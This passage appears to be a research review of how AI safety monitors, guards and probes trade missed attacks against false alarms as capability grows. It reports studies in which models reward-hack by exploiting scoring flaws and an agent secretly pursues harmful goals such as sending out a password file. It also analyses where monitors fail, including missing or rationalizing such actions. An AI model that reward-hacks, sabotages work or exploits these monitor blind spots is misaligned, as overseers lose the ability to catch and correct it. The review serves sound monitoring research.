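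Fourteen of the nineteen guards are general-purpose models that all received the same prompt to judge whether the user's request is malicious, whether a third party is attacking the agent and how harmful the proposed action is. The answers combine into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the guard blocks the step at 0.5 or above. Four more are models that their developers trained to judge agents' actions. The last is a control, a second run of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request.

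The table gives the error rates of the fourteen general-purpose models on the English requests and the separation calculated from those rates. Three models missed nothing. A miss rate of zero would make the separation infinite, so the calculation counts half a miss for each of these models.

| Guard | Misses | False alarms | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 87.2% | 3.9% | 0.6 |
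| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 30.3% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 34.2% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.1% | 37.1% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.6% | 26.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 35.0% | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 22.7% | 29.8% | 1.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 46.0% | 17.2% | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 2.3% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.1% | 27.3% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.3% | 31.3% | 3.2 |
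| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.3 |

The change with size is most striking in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. The smallest version, E2B, catches 13% of the attacks, while the 12B and 26B versions catch all of them. The false-alarm rate also rises, from 4% for E2B to 30% for 12B and 34% for 26B. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers class as frontier models, catch about as many attacks as the larger Gemmas but raise false alarms on only 1% and 7% of the harmless steps.

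### Do misses fall before false alarms?

These figures suggest that a weak guard passes almost everything, a somewhat better one catches nearly every attack but also blocks a third of the harmless steps, and a strong one still catches nearly every attack but avoids most of the false alarms.

This might happen with prompt injection, perhaps because recognizing harmless steps is harder than catching attacks. To catch an attack, a guard may only need to detect an injected instruction in the log. But an agent can read such an instruction, ignore it and carry on with the user's task. To pass those harmless steps, the guard has to determine whether the proposed action follows the injected instruction or the user's request. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flagged harmless steps once an injection had appeared in the log.

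A larger test of prompt-injection detection gives the idea some support. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected web pages that contained injected instructions and made a clean copy of each, identical except for the injection. They then asked 16 general-purpose models which pages in a test set of 9,175 pairs contained an injection. Because half of the pages are clean, the catch rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate as 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-alarm rate. The table shows approximate results for three developers' models reading the pages as HTML.

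| Model | Misses | False alarms | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5% | 48% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 46% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 23% | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4% | 2.6 |

Even the cheapest model from each developer catches about 95% or more of the injections, and the stronger models differ mainly in raising fewer false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and weaker model, fits the start of the sequence because it misses 89% of the injections and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

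As in BELLS-O, even the cheapest models in the table miss few attacks, which explains part of this pattern because stronger models have little room to improve. The benchmark's construction also keeps the miss rates of strong models low. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each vote twice on whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes, so attacks that these models overlook could not enter the test.

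The start of the sequence is harder to support. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call Gemma 4 E2B degenerate because it blocks only 6.5% of all steps, and they leave it out of their interpretation. Without it, the Gemma family starts at a catch rate of 100%. Weak models also don't always err by passing too much. In the web-page test, Mistral NeMo missed 47% of the injections and flagged 45% of the clean pages, which is close to guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged two thirds of the clean pages.

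*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives some evidence that, among models acting as agents, small ones notice fewer attacks than larger ones. Across 5,200 runs, small models identified 4.8% of the injections on the pages they read, medium models 20.7%, large models 13.8% and closed-source models 25.1%. Detection did not rise steadily with size, though, as medium models did better than large ones. The result may also not apply to guards, which are told to look for attacks.

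Several other results from LinguaGuardBench do not fit the sequence. GLM 5.2, which LinguaGuardBench also classes as a frontier model, flags 31% of harmless steps, about as many as Gemma 4 12B. Qwen 3.5 gets worse at catching attacks as it grows, with the 4B version missing 1.1% of them and the 9B version missing 13.6%. The 9B version raises fewer false alarms, but its separation is also lower, so a higher threshold does not fully explain its misses. Nvidia's two small Nemotron models show the same reversal, although they may belong to different generations.

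The comparison also mixes model families, so capability alone may not explain the drop in false-alarm rate from Gemma 4 12B's 30% to Claude Sonnet 5's 7%. The drop may not even reflect much improvement in detection, since the estimated separation is 3.5 for Gemma and 3.7 for Sonnet. If an operator could raise Gemma's threshold until it flagged 7.2% of harmless steps, as Sonnet does, the two-bell-curve model predicts that it would miss about 2% of attacks, compared with Sonnet's 1.2%. This estimate is rough because Gemma missed none of the 352 attacks, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 0.9%. In that case, its separation would be 2.9 and the predicted miss rate 7 or 8%. Even so, the threshold could account for most of the observed gap between the two models.

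Mou and colleagues show how much the threshold alone can change both error rates on these 1,220 steps. They had models rate each step as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, then scored the ratings in two modes. Strict mode counts "potentially unsafe" as a flag, and loose mode counts it as a pass. The labels on these steps have no middle category, so only the guard's threshold changes between the modes. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and catch rates.

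| Model | Misses, strict | False alarms, strict | Misses, loose | False alarms, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 25% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 78% | 54% | 13% |

Qwen2.5-7B looks like an over-cautious guard in strict mode and like one that misses most attacks in loose mode, so its place in the supposed sequence depends on how the evaluator treats one rating. GPT-4o is the better detector in either mode. Its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B appears almost entirely as fewer false alarms in strict mode and mainly as fewer misses in loose mode.

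LinguaGuardBench uses the equivalent of strict mode, since a score of 0.5 is enough to block a step. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their prompt gives open models high false-alarm rates. A threshold of 1 would remove many of those false alarms and let few more attacks through if the mid-sized guards behave like GPT-4o, but it would let many attacks through if they behave like Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers tried the higher threshold only to measure how often translation changed a verdict, so their results do not show which is the case.

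The results for the Claude models in the web-page test support the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 has fewer false alarms than Sonnet 5 (4% versus 25%) but more misses (20% versus 1%), and its separation is no higher. The wording of the task also matters. Chen and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to check the finished pages and kept a pair only if its clean page passed as benign. When they later gave the same model the detection prompt, it flagged a quarter of the clean pages.

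Chen and colleagues also trained a detector with only 0.8 billion parameters on 29,500 other pairs from their collection. On HTML pages it missed about 2% of the injections and flagged 1.4% of the clean pages, which was better than any of the general-purpose models. During training it had to score each attacked page above its clean copy, so it could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. A small model can evidently make few errors of both kinds when its training closely matches the task, although this detector had the advantage of being tested on pages from the same collection.

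The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the full sequence. When the prompt makes even weak models cautious enough to catch nearly every attack, using a more capable model mostly reduces false alarms. With a less cautious prompt, the same improvement in detection can instead reduce missed attacks.

### What happens when the request is translated

The main experiment in LinguaGuardBench varies the difficulty of the input and keeps the guard fixed. The researchers translated the 58 requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the log, the proposed action and the label unchanged. Any change in the verdict therefore had to come from the language of the request or from randomness in the guard.

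The researchers measured the randomness in each guard's verdicts with a placebo, a copy of the English request with an extra space at the end and any double spaces collapsed. These edits should not affect a guard's verdicts. They changed none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts but 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's. For each guard, the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts changed by the placebo from the share changed by translation.

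Across the nine guards below 13 billion parameters included in the average, the adjusted share of changed verdicts ranged from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had a smaller effect. Verdicts changed more often in languages with less training data, though Amharic was also the only one of the five languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

Whether a guard missed more harmful steps or raised more false alarms tended to depend on its size. Every statistically significant drop in the catch rate occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B's catch rate fell by between 3.1 and 7.4 points in each of the five languages, and Qwen 3.5 9B's fell by 3.1 points in Swahili. In guards with 12 billion parameters or more, only the false alarm rate changed significantly, and it usually rose. The share of harmless steps that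 Nemotron 3.5 30B flagged rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 points in Amharic.

Language had little effect on the frontier models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in the three languages tested. GLM 5.2's only significant shift was a fall of 1.1 points in false alarms in French.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger interpret the split as two kinds of failure. They think a mid-sized guard can still recognise an attack but becomes more likely to flag any action, while a small guard can no longer distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that small guards interpret their input less well, since it found that smaller guards generally relied more on a surface cue than larger guards in the same family.

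However, the guards' starting error rates could produce much of the split without any difference in kind. Nemotron 3.5 30B starts with 34% false alarms and 2% misses. Many harmless steps score near its threshold, but few attacks do. Under the two-bell-curve model, if translation raised all of its scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, false alarms would rise by 3.7 points and misses would fall by only 0.5. Lowering all the scores by the same amount would also change false alarms far more than misses.

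Nemotron Nano 9B starts with 46% misses and 17% false alarms, so many attacks lie close to its threshold. If its scores all dropped by a tenth of a standard deviation, misses would rise by 4 points and false alarms would fall by about 2.4. In Amharic, the guard's misses rose by 7.4 points and its false alarms fell by 1.4. A change of threshold alone would have reduced false alarms by more, so this guard probably lost some ability to recognise attacks. Its separation fell from about 1.05 to 0.92.

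Qwen 3.5 4B is a useful check because it is small but starts with a miss rate of only 1.1%. It lost no catches in any language. Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B caught every attack in every language tested, so they had many catches to lose but probably few attacks near the threshold. Llama 4 Maverick is a better test of the larger guards because it starts with a miss rate of 9%. It had no significant loss in German, French or Turkish, but one guard in three languages is limited evidence.

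Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the link with size as a tendency rather than a threshold, and name exceptions. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained to judge tool calls, has 7.6 billion parameters but behaved like the mid-sized guards. Its false alarms rose by 3.6 points in German and 2.8 in Turkish. The four purpose-built guards changed more verdicts than general-purpose models of similar size, and they changed in different directions. ShieldAgent's false alarms fell by 4 to 8 points in every language. Safiron's catch rate fell by about 3 points in Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. AgentDoG still flagged every attack and changed its verdicts only on harmless steps.

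The researchers also warn that their confidence intervals are "likely too narrow" because they calculated them as if the 589 agent runs were independent. They translated only 58 requests, and one awkward translation affects every run that uses it. For example, a single Turkish request raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92% across 26 steps. They also added the six small general-purpose guards, along with Swahili and Amharic, after registering their plan, so the planned test did not include the contrast between small and mid-sized guards.

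Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict with and without the user's request on all 3,660 paired English trials. Its stability under translation therefore does not show how well it reads Amharic, because it needed only the agent's log to reach its verdicts.

The same fact limits how far the 1.2% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary use, where an action is often harmless only because the user asked for it. Deleting a remote branch, for example, is fine if the user wanted it gone. A guard that ignores the request cannot tell whether the user wanted the deletion, and LinguaGuardBench does not penalise it for this.

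### Misses that capability may not explain

Even a very capable monitor can only use the information it receives. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) works out the best performance any monitor could achieve with a given input and measures how far language models fall short of it.

Xu's main example is a service that stores personal data for many customers. A fault may cause the assistant to answer one customer with a detail from another's record. A monitor reads the conversation and approves or blocks it. If the assistant states a plausible delivery address, nothing in the conversation shows whose address it is. To find out, someone would have to rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes.

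Xu measures how much the conversation reveals with total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Let P₀ be the distribution of conversations when the service works properly and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The TV between them is 0 if leaks and normal answers look exactly alike, and 1 if no conversation could come from both distributions.

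Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that they catch and the share of clean conversations that they approve. For any monitor that reads a single conversation,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

To prove this, let A be the set of conversations that the monitor approves. It approves clean conversations with probability P₀(A) and catches leaks with probability 1 − P₁(A). The average of these is ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)). By the definition of TV, P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV, so the average is at most ½ + ½TV. A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly those conversations that are more likely when the service works properly than when it leaks.

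The limit can also be written in terms of the two errors, as

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

With a TV of 0.5, a monitor that flags 1% of clean conversations must miss at least 49% of leaks, however capable it is. With a TV of 0, the two rates add up to 100% for every monitor, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

For two bell curves of equal width, TV is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, and the limit becomes Φ(d′/2). At a separation (d′) of 2, the limit is 84%, matching the 16% error rate of a classifier with its threshold midway between the averages. A guard's separation describes its scores, whereas Xu's TV describes the conversations, so a guard can have a low separation on items that a better guard would distinguish easily.

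To measure the difference, Xu built conversations with a known total variation distance (TV). The conversations use 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. A coin toss decides which of two values belongs to the customer, so leaks are undetectable. Xu then replaced a growing share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The TV equals that share. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field reaches the limit at every TV level, and scores 100% when TV is 1.

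Nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9% at that point, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do detectably better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71). But with nine models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability.

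Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with and without the instruction, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which removed 61% of the shortfall. When TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the limit implies. Xu concludes that limited capability does not explain most of the shortfall, because the same models could do most of the task once told what to look for. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained, and Xu accepts that capability may account for them.

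That conclusion depends on what counts as capability. Part of being a good reviewer is working out what to check without being told, and a stronger model might do this. Xu's monitors had little chance to, because they had to give only a verdict, in at most 40 tokens (about 30 words), which left almost no room for reasoning. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current models that reason before each verdict might need the instruction less.

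The experiment also shows that changing the model can shift errors from one type to the other without changing the ability to detect leaks. On cases that no monitor could decide, Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the conversation, but they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean conversations. An operator who replaced Llama with Claude would have seen misses fall sharply, although neither model had any information to distinguish leaks from normal answers.

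More information helped the monitors, especially when they also had a rule for using it. When Xu gave them the result of an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two answers, their average balanced accuracy rose from 50.5% to 90.0%. With the second run but no rule, it was 65.8%. When Xu asked them to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it, accuracy was 50.4%, no better than chance.

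The monitors' rule then determined which error remained. Some of Xu's test answers mentioned a second personal detail in passing, which could also leak. Monitors told to compare only the requested detail flagged 0.9% of clean conversations but caught 1.4% of the leaks of the second detail. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean conversations.

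## Miss rates when false alarms are held fixed

When researchers compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate, the only possible improvement from a better monitor is fewer misses. These studies therefore measure how much capability helps, but not which error would fall if an operator installed a better monitor and kept its default threshold.

Few such studies cover models of many sizes. The most detailed measurements are of probes, scored mainly by AUROC. With some assumptions, we can convert AUROC into a miss rate at a chosen false-alarm rate.

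### How probe error falls with model size

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they varied the number of labelled training examples from 32 to a million.

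They first had to build harder test data. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that used only the presence of words and word pairs reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe could do well on such data by detecting vocabulary, and larger models would have had little room to improve.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the text that decides the label. In the truth dataset, one statement answers a factual question correctly and the other answers it incorrectly, for example by naming the wrong military branch for a particular veteran. The sycophancy dataset turns these statements into conversations in which a user makes the claim and an assistant agrees with it. The policy violation dataset pairs the same content with two rules, only one of which it breaks.

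The general harm dataset pairs harmful requests with harmless near-copies. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable banknotes at home, and the harmless one is about stage money. The jailbreak dataset places these pairs inside jailbreak templates, and the prompt injection dataset places them inside emails, web pages and tool outputs that an agent might read. Each dataset has a test set of 36,000 examples.

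Wu and Wei define probe error as E = 1 − AUROC. It is the chance that a random harmless item scores above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. On truth judgement, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to 0.056 for the largest. The seven sizes lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that error follows a power law:

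E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error of a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls as N grows. For Qwen2.5 on truth judgement, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the predicted error by about 14% (2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86).

The second law adds the number of labels, D. With no labels, the probe guesses and its error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the floor E(N), which only a larger model can lower. Wu and Wei found that after D labels, the error has covered roughly D / (D + D₀) of the distance from 0.5 to the floor, where D₀ is the number of labels needed to get halfway. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway, and the 72B model needed only 240. Across the seven sizes, D₀ fell roughly in proportion to the square root of N, so they replaced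 it with B/√N and obtained

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5 on truth judgement, B is about 3,400. The 7B model, for example, has a floor of 0.095. With 10,000 labels, the last fraction is 0.11, so 11% of the distance between 0.5 and the floor remains, and the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11 = 0.14. More labels could lower the error to 0.095 at best.

The first law fits better than the second. No Qwen2.5 model lies more than 0.012 from the line for size, but the formula with labels is off by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The square root is also only a rough average. On truth judgement, the exponents Wu and Wei fitted for each family ranged from 0.11 for Mistral's Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5.

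How much a larger model helps depends on the family. On truth judgement, each doubling of model size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Gemma 4, 14% in Qwen2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. Some of these families have only two or three sizes, so their slopes are uncertain. The fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of family and task, by about 3% to 35% per doubling.

Moving up a single model size reduces error less reliably. Of the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, one showed slightly higher error for the larger model on truth judgement. The slope became stable only when the largest model compared was about ten times the size of the smallest. An operator who moves up one size may therefore see no improvement even if the law holds.

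Capability gained through training also helps, even when model size stays fixed. Wu and Wei probed the 7B version of OLMo-3 at several points during its training, using a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token. On truth judgement, the error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released model. Instruction training usually lowered the error further. In Qwen2.5, it cut the error by 13% to 40%, depending on model size.

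### From probe error to missed items

In the two-bell-curve model, these errors of 0.18 and 0.056 correspond to separations of about 1.3 and 2.2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model predicts that the probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model misses 85% of false statements and the probe on the largest misses 53%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the predictions are 96% and 80%.

Predicted misses at 1% false alarms therefore fall much more slowly than probe error as models grow. The largest model is 147 times the size of the smallest. Between the two, probe error falls by more than two thirds, or roughly 15% per doubling in size, while predicted misses fall by only 38%, or about 6% per doubling. Much of the gain in AUROC comes from false-alarm rates that are too high for most operators to accept.

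If the operator instead holds the miss rate at 10%, the same gain lowers the predicted false-alarm rate from about 49% to 17%. The probe measurements give no reason to prefer either way of describing the gain.

The table extends the illustration to all six tasks, comparing the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models with a million labels. The errors come from the fitted power laws, except those for truth, which are measured.

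| Task | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Probe error, 0.5B → 72B | Predicted misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 60% → 16% |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 81% → 28% |
| Truth | 0.86 | 0.18 → 0.06 | 85% → 53% |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 87% → 60% |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.11 → 0.04 | 71% → 45% |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 80% → 57% |

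The general harm and jailbreak rows are the most useful pair to compare because they contain the same requests. Putting a request inside a jailbreak template raises the error at every model size, and increasing the size helps less. If the illustration is roughly right, a 72B model misses requests in a template about as often as a 0.5B model misses plain ones.

These figures depend on the shape of the curves. If harmful scores spread 1.3 times as widely as harmless ones, the ratio that fitted Qwen3Guard's two readings earlier, the predicted miss rates on truth judgement are 74% and 41% instead of 85% and 53%. The drop from the first rate to the second is about the same size in both cases.

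Wu and Wei tested whether their laws hold for misses by refitting both formulas with the measured miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate in place of the probe error. A probe that guesses at random misses 99% of harmful items at 1% false alarms, so the value for guessing changed from 0.5 to 0.99, or to 0.999 at 0.1% false alarms. For the more elaborate probe on four of the tasks, the fitted miss rates were typically within 2 to 6 percentage points of the measured ones at 1% false alarms, and within 1 to 3 points at 0.1%. The fit was about as good as for probe error.

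This supports the claim that misses fall smoothly with size when false alarms are fixed. It does not confirm the percentages in the table, because Wu and Wei report how closely the formulas fit but not the miss rates themselves. The close fit at a 0.1% false alarm rate may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If most probes miss 80% to 99% of items at that rate, the miss rates vary too little to fall far from any reasonable curve.

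The percentages would also differ on real traffic. In these datasets, every harmless item is a near-copy of a harmful one, while most requests to a chatbot don't resemble harmful ones. A probe that flags 1% of the near-copies would probably flag a far smaller share of ordinary requests, so its operator could lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests. The comparison between model sizes is more likely to hold on real traffic than the percentages themselves.

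### The size is that of the model being read

In these laws, N is the size of the model whose activations the probe reads. The probe stays tiny. On the 7B model, the simple design has 3,584 weights, and the more elaborate one, which reads every layer at every token, has about 100,000. The results show that a larger model's activations make harm easier to detect, but not how well a separate, weaker monitor would do if it could read only what the larger model writes.

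A developer that can probe its own most capable model benefits, because the probe improves as the model does. The probe also needs fewer labels on a more capable model. To reach an error of 0.10 on general harm, the more elaborate probe needed about 560,000 labels on the 0.5B model and 120 on the 72B model.

An operator could instead have a smaller, trusted model read a strong model's output, and probe the smaller model. In the six datasets, too, the models read texts they had not written, so N would presumably be the smaller model's size, and the probe would have that model's higher error. This is an inference, because none of the six datasets tests whether an agent is sabotaging its work.

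A more elaborate probe can make up for part of the difference. With a million labels on truth judgement, a probe that read every layer and token beat one that read a single layer at the last token by 0.08 AUROC on the 0.5B model, but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. With few labels, the elaborate probe did worse at every model size, so an operator with a small model needs a lot of labelled data to benefit from it.

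### Monitors that read transcripts

Most monitors are language models that read what another model wrote or did. Studies of these monitors rarely fix the false-alarm rate, and many use a score that combines the two errors. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, multiplied the catch rate by the share of harmless items the monitor passes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which measures how training changes the readability of a model's reasoning, uses the same score.

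When false alarms are rare, the product of the catch rate and the share of harmless items left unflagged depends mostly on the miss rate. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.59. Halving its misses raises the score to 0.79, while halving its false alarms raises it only to 0.60, although reviewers would then have half as many mistaken flags to read.

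When a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour but also flags 30% of harmless cases, reducing false alarms raises its score more than reducing misses. Its score is 0.67 (0.95 × 0.70). Halving its misses adds less than 0.02, while halving its false alarms adds 0.14. Guan and colleagues' monitors were closer to this case, since they caught most of the misbehaviour and lost much more of their score to false alarms than to misses. A rise in the score is therefore evidence of fewer misses only if the false-alarm rate is known to be low.

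The score also depends on both the monitor and the model being watched. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats it as a property of the watched model, and uses Qwen2.5-32B as its main monitor throughout. With the monitor fixed, a higher score can reasonably count as evidence that the watched model has become easier to read. Researchers comparing different monitors likewise have to keep the watched model fixed.

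In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. They trained eight models to do this on mathematics problems. For four, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. For the other four, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct.

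Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the hacking models' reasoning, mixed with reasoning from models trained without the flaw, and judged each solution genuine or hacked. Larger monitors had higher F1 scores for all eight models. Most of the gain came between 7B and 14B, and the 72B monitor was not much better than the 14B one. Hacked solutions from more capable models were harder for monitors of every size to detect.

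This is weaker evidence about misses than a comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate would be. The monitors gave default verdicts, and F1 could have risen because of fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both. The largest monitors were also much bigger than the models they monitored, which is the opposite of having to use a weak monitor on a strong model.

The gain beyond 14B was probably small because the reasoning revealed so little. Some models solved the problem normally, then put a minus sign in front of the answer. In a related test, Wang and colleagues also found that the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning to detect hacking. More capable models make fewer such errors, which would explain why they were harder to catch. This reliance could also cause false alarms when an honest model's reasoning is sloppy.

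The researchers labeled the solutions using tests the monitors could not run. They gave the model a wrong answer in place of the right one and checked whether it then failed, or they scored its solution again with the flaw removed. Xu's experiment with leaked personal details found a similar gap. Monitors did far better when they were given the result of a second run and a rule for using it.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector on this principle. It cuts the model's reasoning short at several points, forces an answer each time and measures how early the answer earns the reward. A model that got the answer from the flaw can earn the reward almost immediately. In one mathematics test, this detector reached an F1 close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for the 72B monitor. In the matching programming test, it scored about 0.6, while a 32B monitor scored below 0.1. The information from the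 forced answers improved detection more than replacing a 14B monitor with a 72B one did.

### Weak monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive models as monitors of a much stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which was doing system administration. In 1,037 recorded runs from the MonitoringBench benchmark, the agent also pursued a hidden harmful goal, and the benchmark's designers had deliberately made these runs hard to detect. Another 620 runs were harmless. The researchers fixed the false-alarm rate by setting each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the harmless runs.

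The monitors worked in two stages. An extractor read the whole log and picked out at least ten steps that deserved attention, and an evaluator read only those steps and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. In one version, the monitors also received hints, produced mostly by ordinary programs. The hints listed steps that used the same files, findings from a security scanner and actions that went beyond the user's request.

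Hints raised AUROC for all six monitors and reduced misses at 5% false alarms for five of them. The weakest monitors gained up to 19 percentage points in catch rate, and the slightly stronger ones gained up to 8. Even with hints, Qwen3.6-Flash, which the researchers single out for an impressive result, missed 48% of the attacks.

In a smaller experiment to separate the effects of the two stages, the researchers replaced the weak GPT-4.1-mini with a stronger model in one stage or both. The experiment used 200 harmful and 200 harmless runs, all with hints.

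| Extractor | Evaluator | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 79% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.81 | 57% |

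With false alarms fixed, a more capable monitor had a miss rate 25 to 33 percentage points lower. Most of that gain came from the evaluator. Ben-Levi and colleagues calculate that a better evaluator alone closed 84% of the AUROC gap with Qwen3.6-Flash and 91% with GPT-5.4-mini. For the gap in miss rates, the figures are about 85% and 68%, so a better extractor matters somewhat more at low false-alarm rates than the AUROC figures suggest.

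These results include both AUROC and measured miss rates, so they can be used to check the two-bell-curve model. For an AUROC of 0.68, the equal-width model predicts 84% misses at 5% false alarms, close to the measured 82%. For 0.81, it predicts 66%, but the two stronger monitors missed only 49% and 57%. The measured values would fit if harmful scores spread about 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as harmless ones. The equal-width model may overestimate the probes' miss rates for the same reason.

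The experiment had only 200 harmless runs, so a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to ten of them, and a few unusual runs could move the threshold and change the miss rate by several points. The eight-point difference between the two stronger monitors could be chance, but their advantage over GPT-4.1-mini is too large to be explained by chance. The three models also come from different developers or generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

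Averaging five scores for the same set of steps also reduced misses, from 49% to 40% for Qwen3.6-Flash, from 57% to 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 82% to 78% for GPT-4.1-mini. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that weak monitors detect more when given more computation per verdict, although the weakest monitor improved the least here. Averaging reduces only the random variation in a monitor's scores, so it doesn't help with attacks that the monitor consistently scores too low.

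### Why weak and strong monitors miss different things

A monitor can miss an attack because it does not notice the harmful action or because it notices the action but misjudges it. Ben-Levi and colleagues took 200 missed attacks from each of the six monitors without hints. They had Claude Opus 5 read each evaluator's reasoning alongside a description of the real attack and sort the miss into one of four classes from MonitoringBench.

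Suppose an agent is asked to tidy a server and also sends a password file to an outside address. In a detection failure, the monitor's reasoning never mentions anything harmful. In a partial detection, the monitor notes that the agent read the password file but misses the transfer. In a rationalization, it describes the transfer but accepts an innocent explanation, such as a routine backup. In a calibration failure, it describes the transfer without settling on an innocent explanation, but gives a score below the threshold.

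Of the 1,200 misses, 621 were detection failures, 34 were partial detections, 273 were rationalizations and 272 were calibration failures. In the last two classes, which make up nearly half of the misses, the monitor fully described the harmful action but still let it pass. The classification depends on one model's judgement, and the last two classes are hard to tell apart because they differ in whether the monitor accepted an excuse or only considered it.

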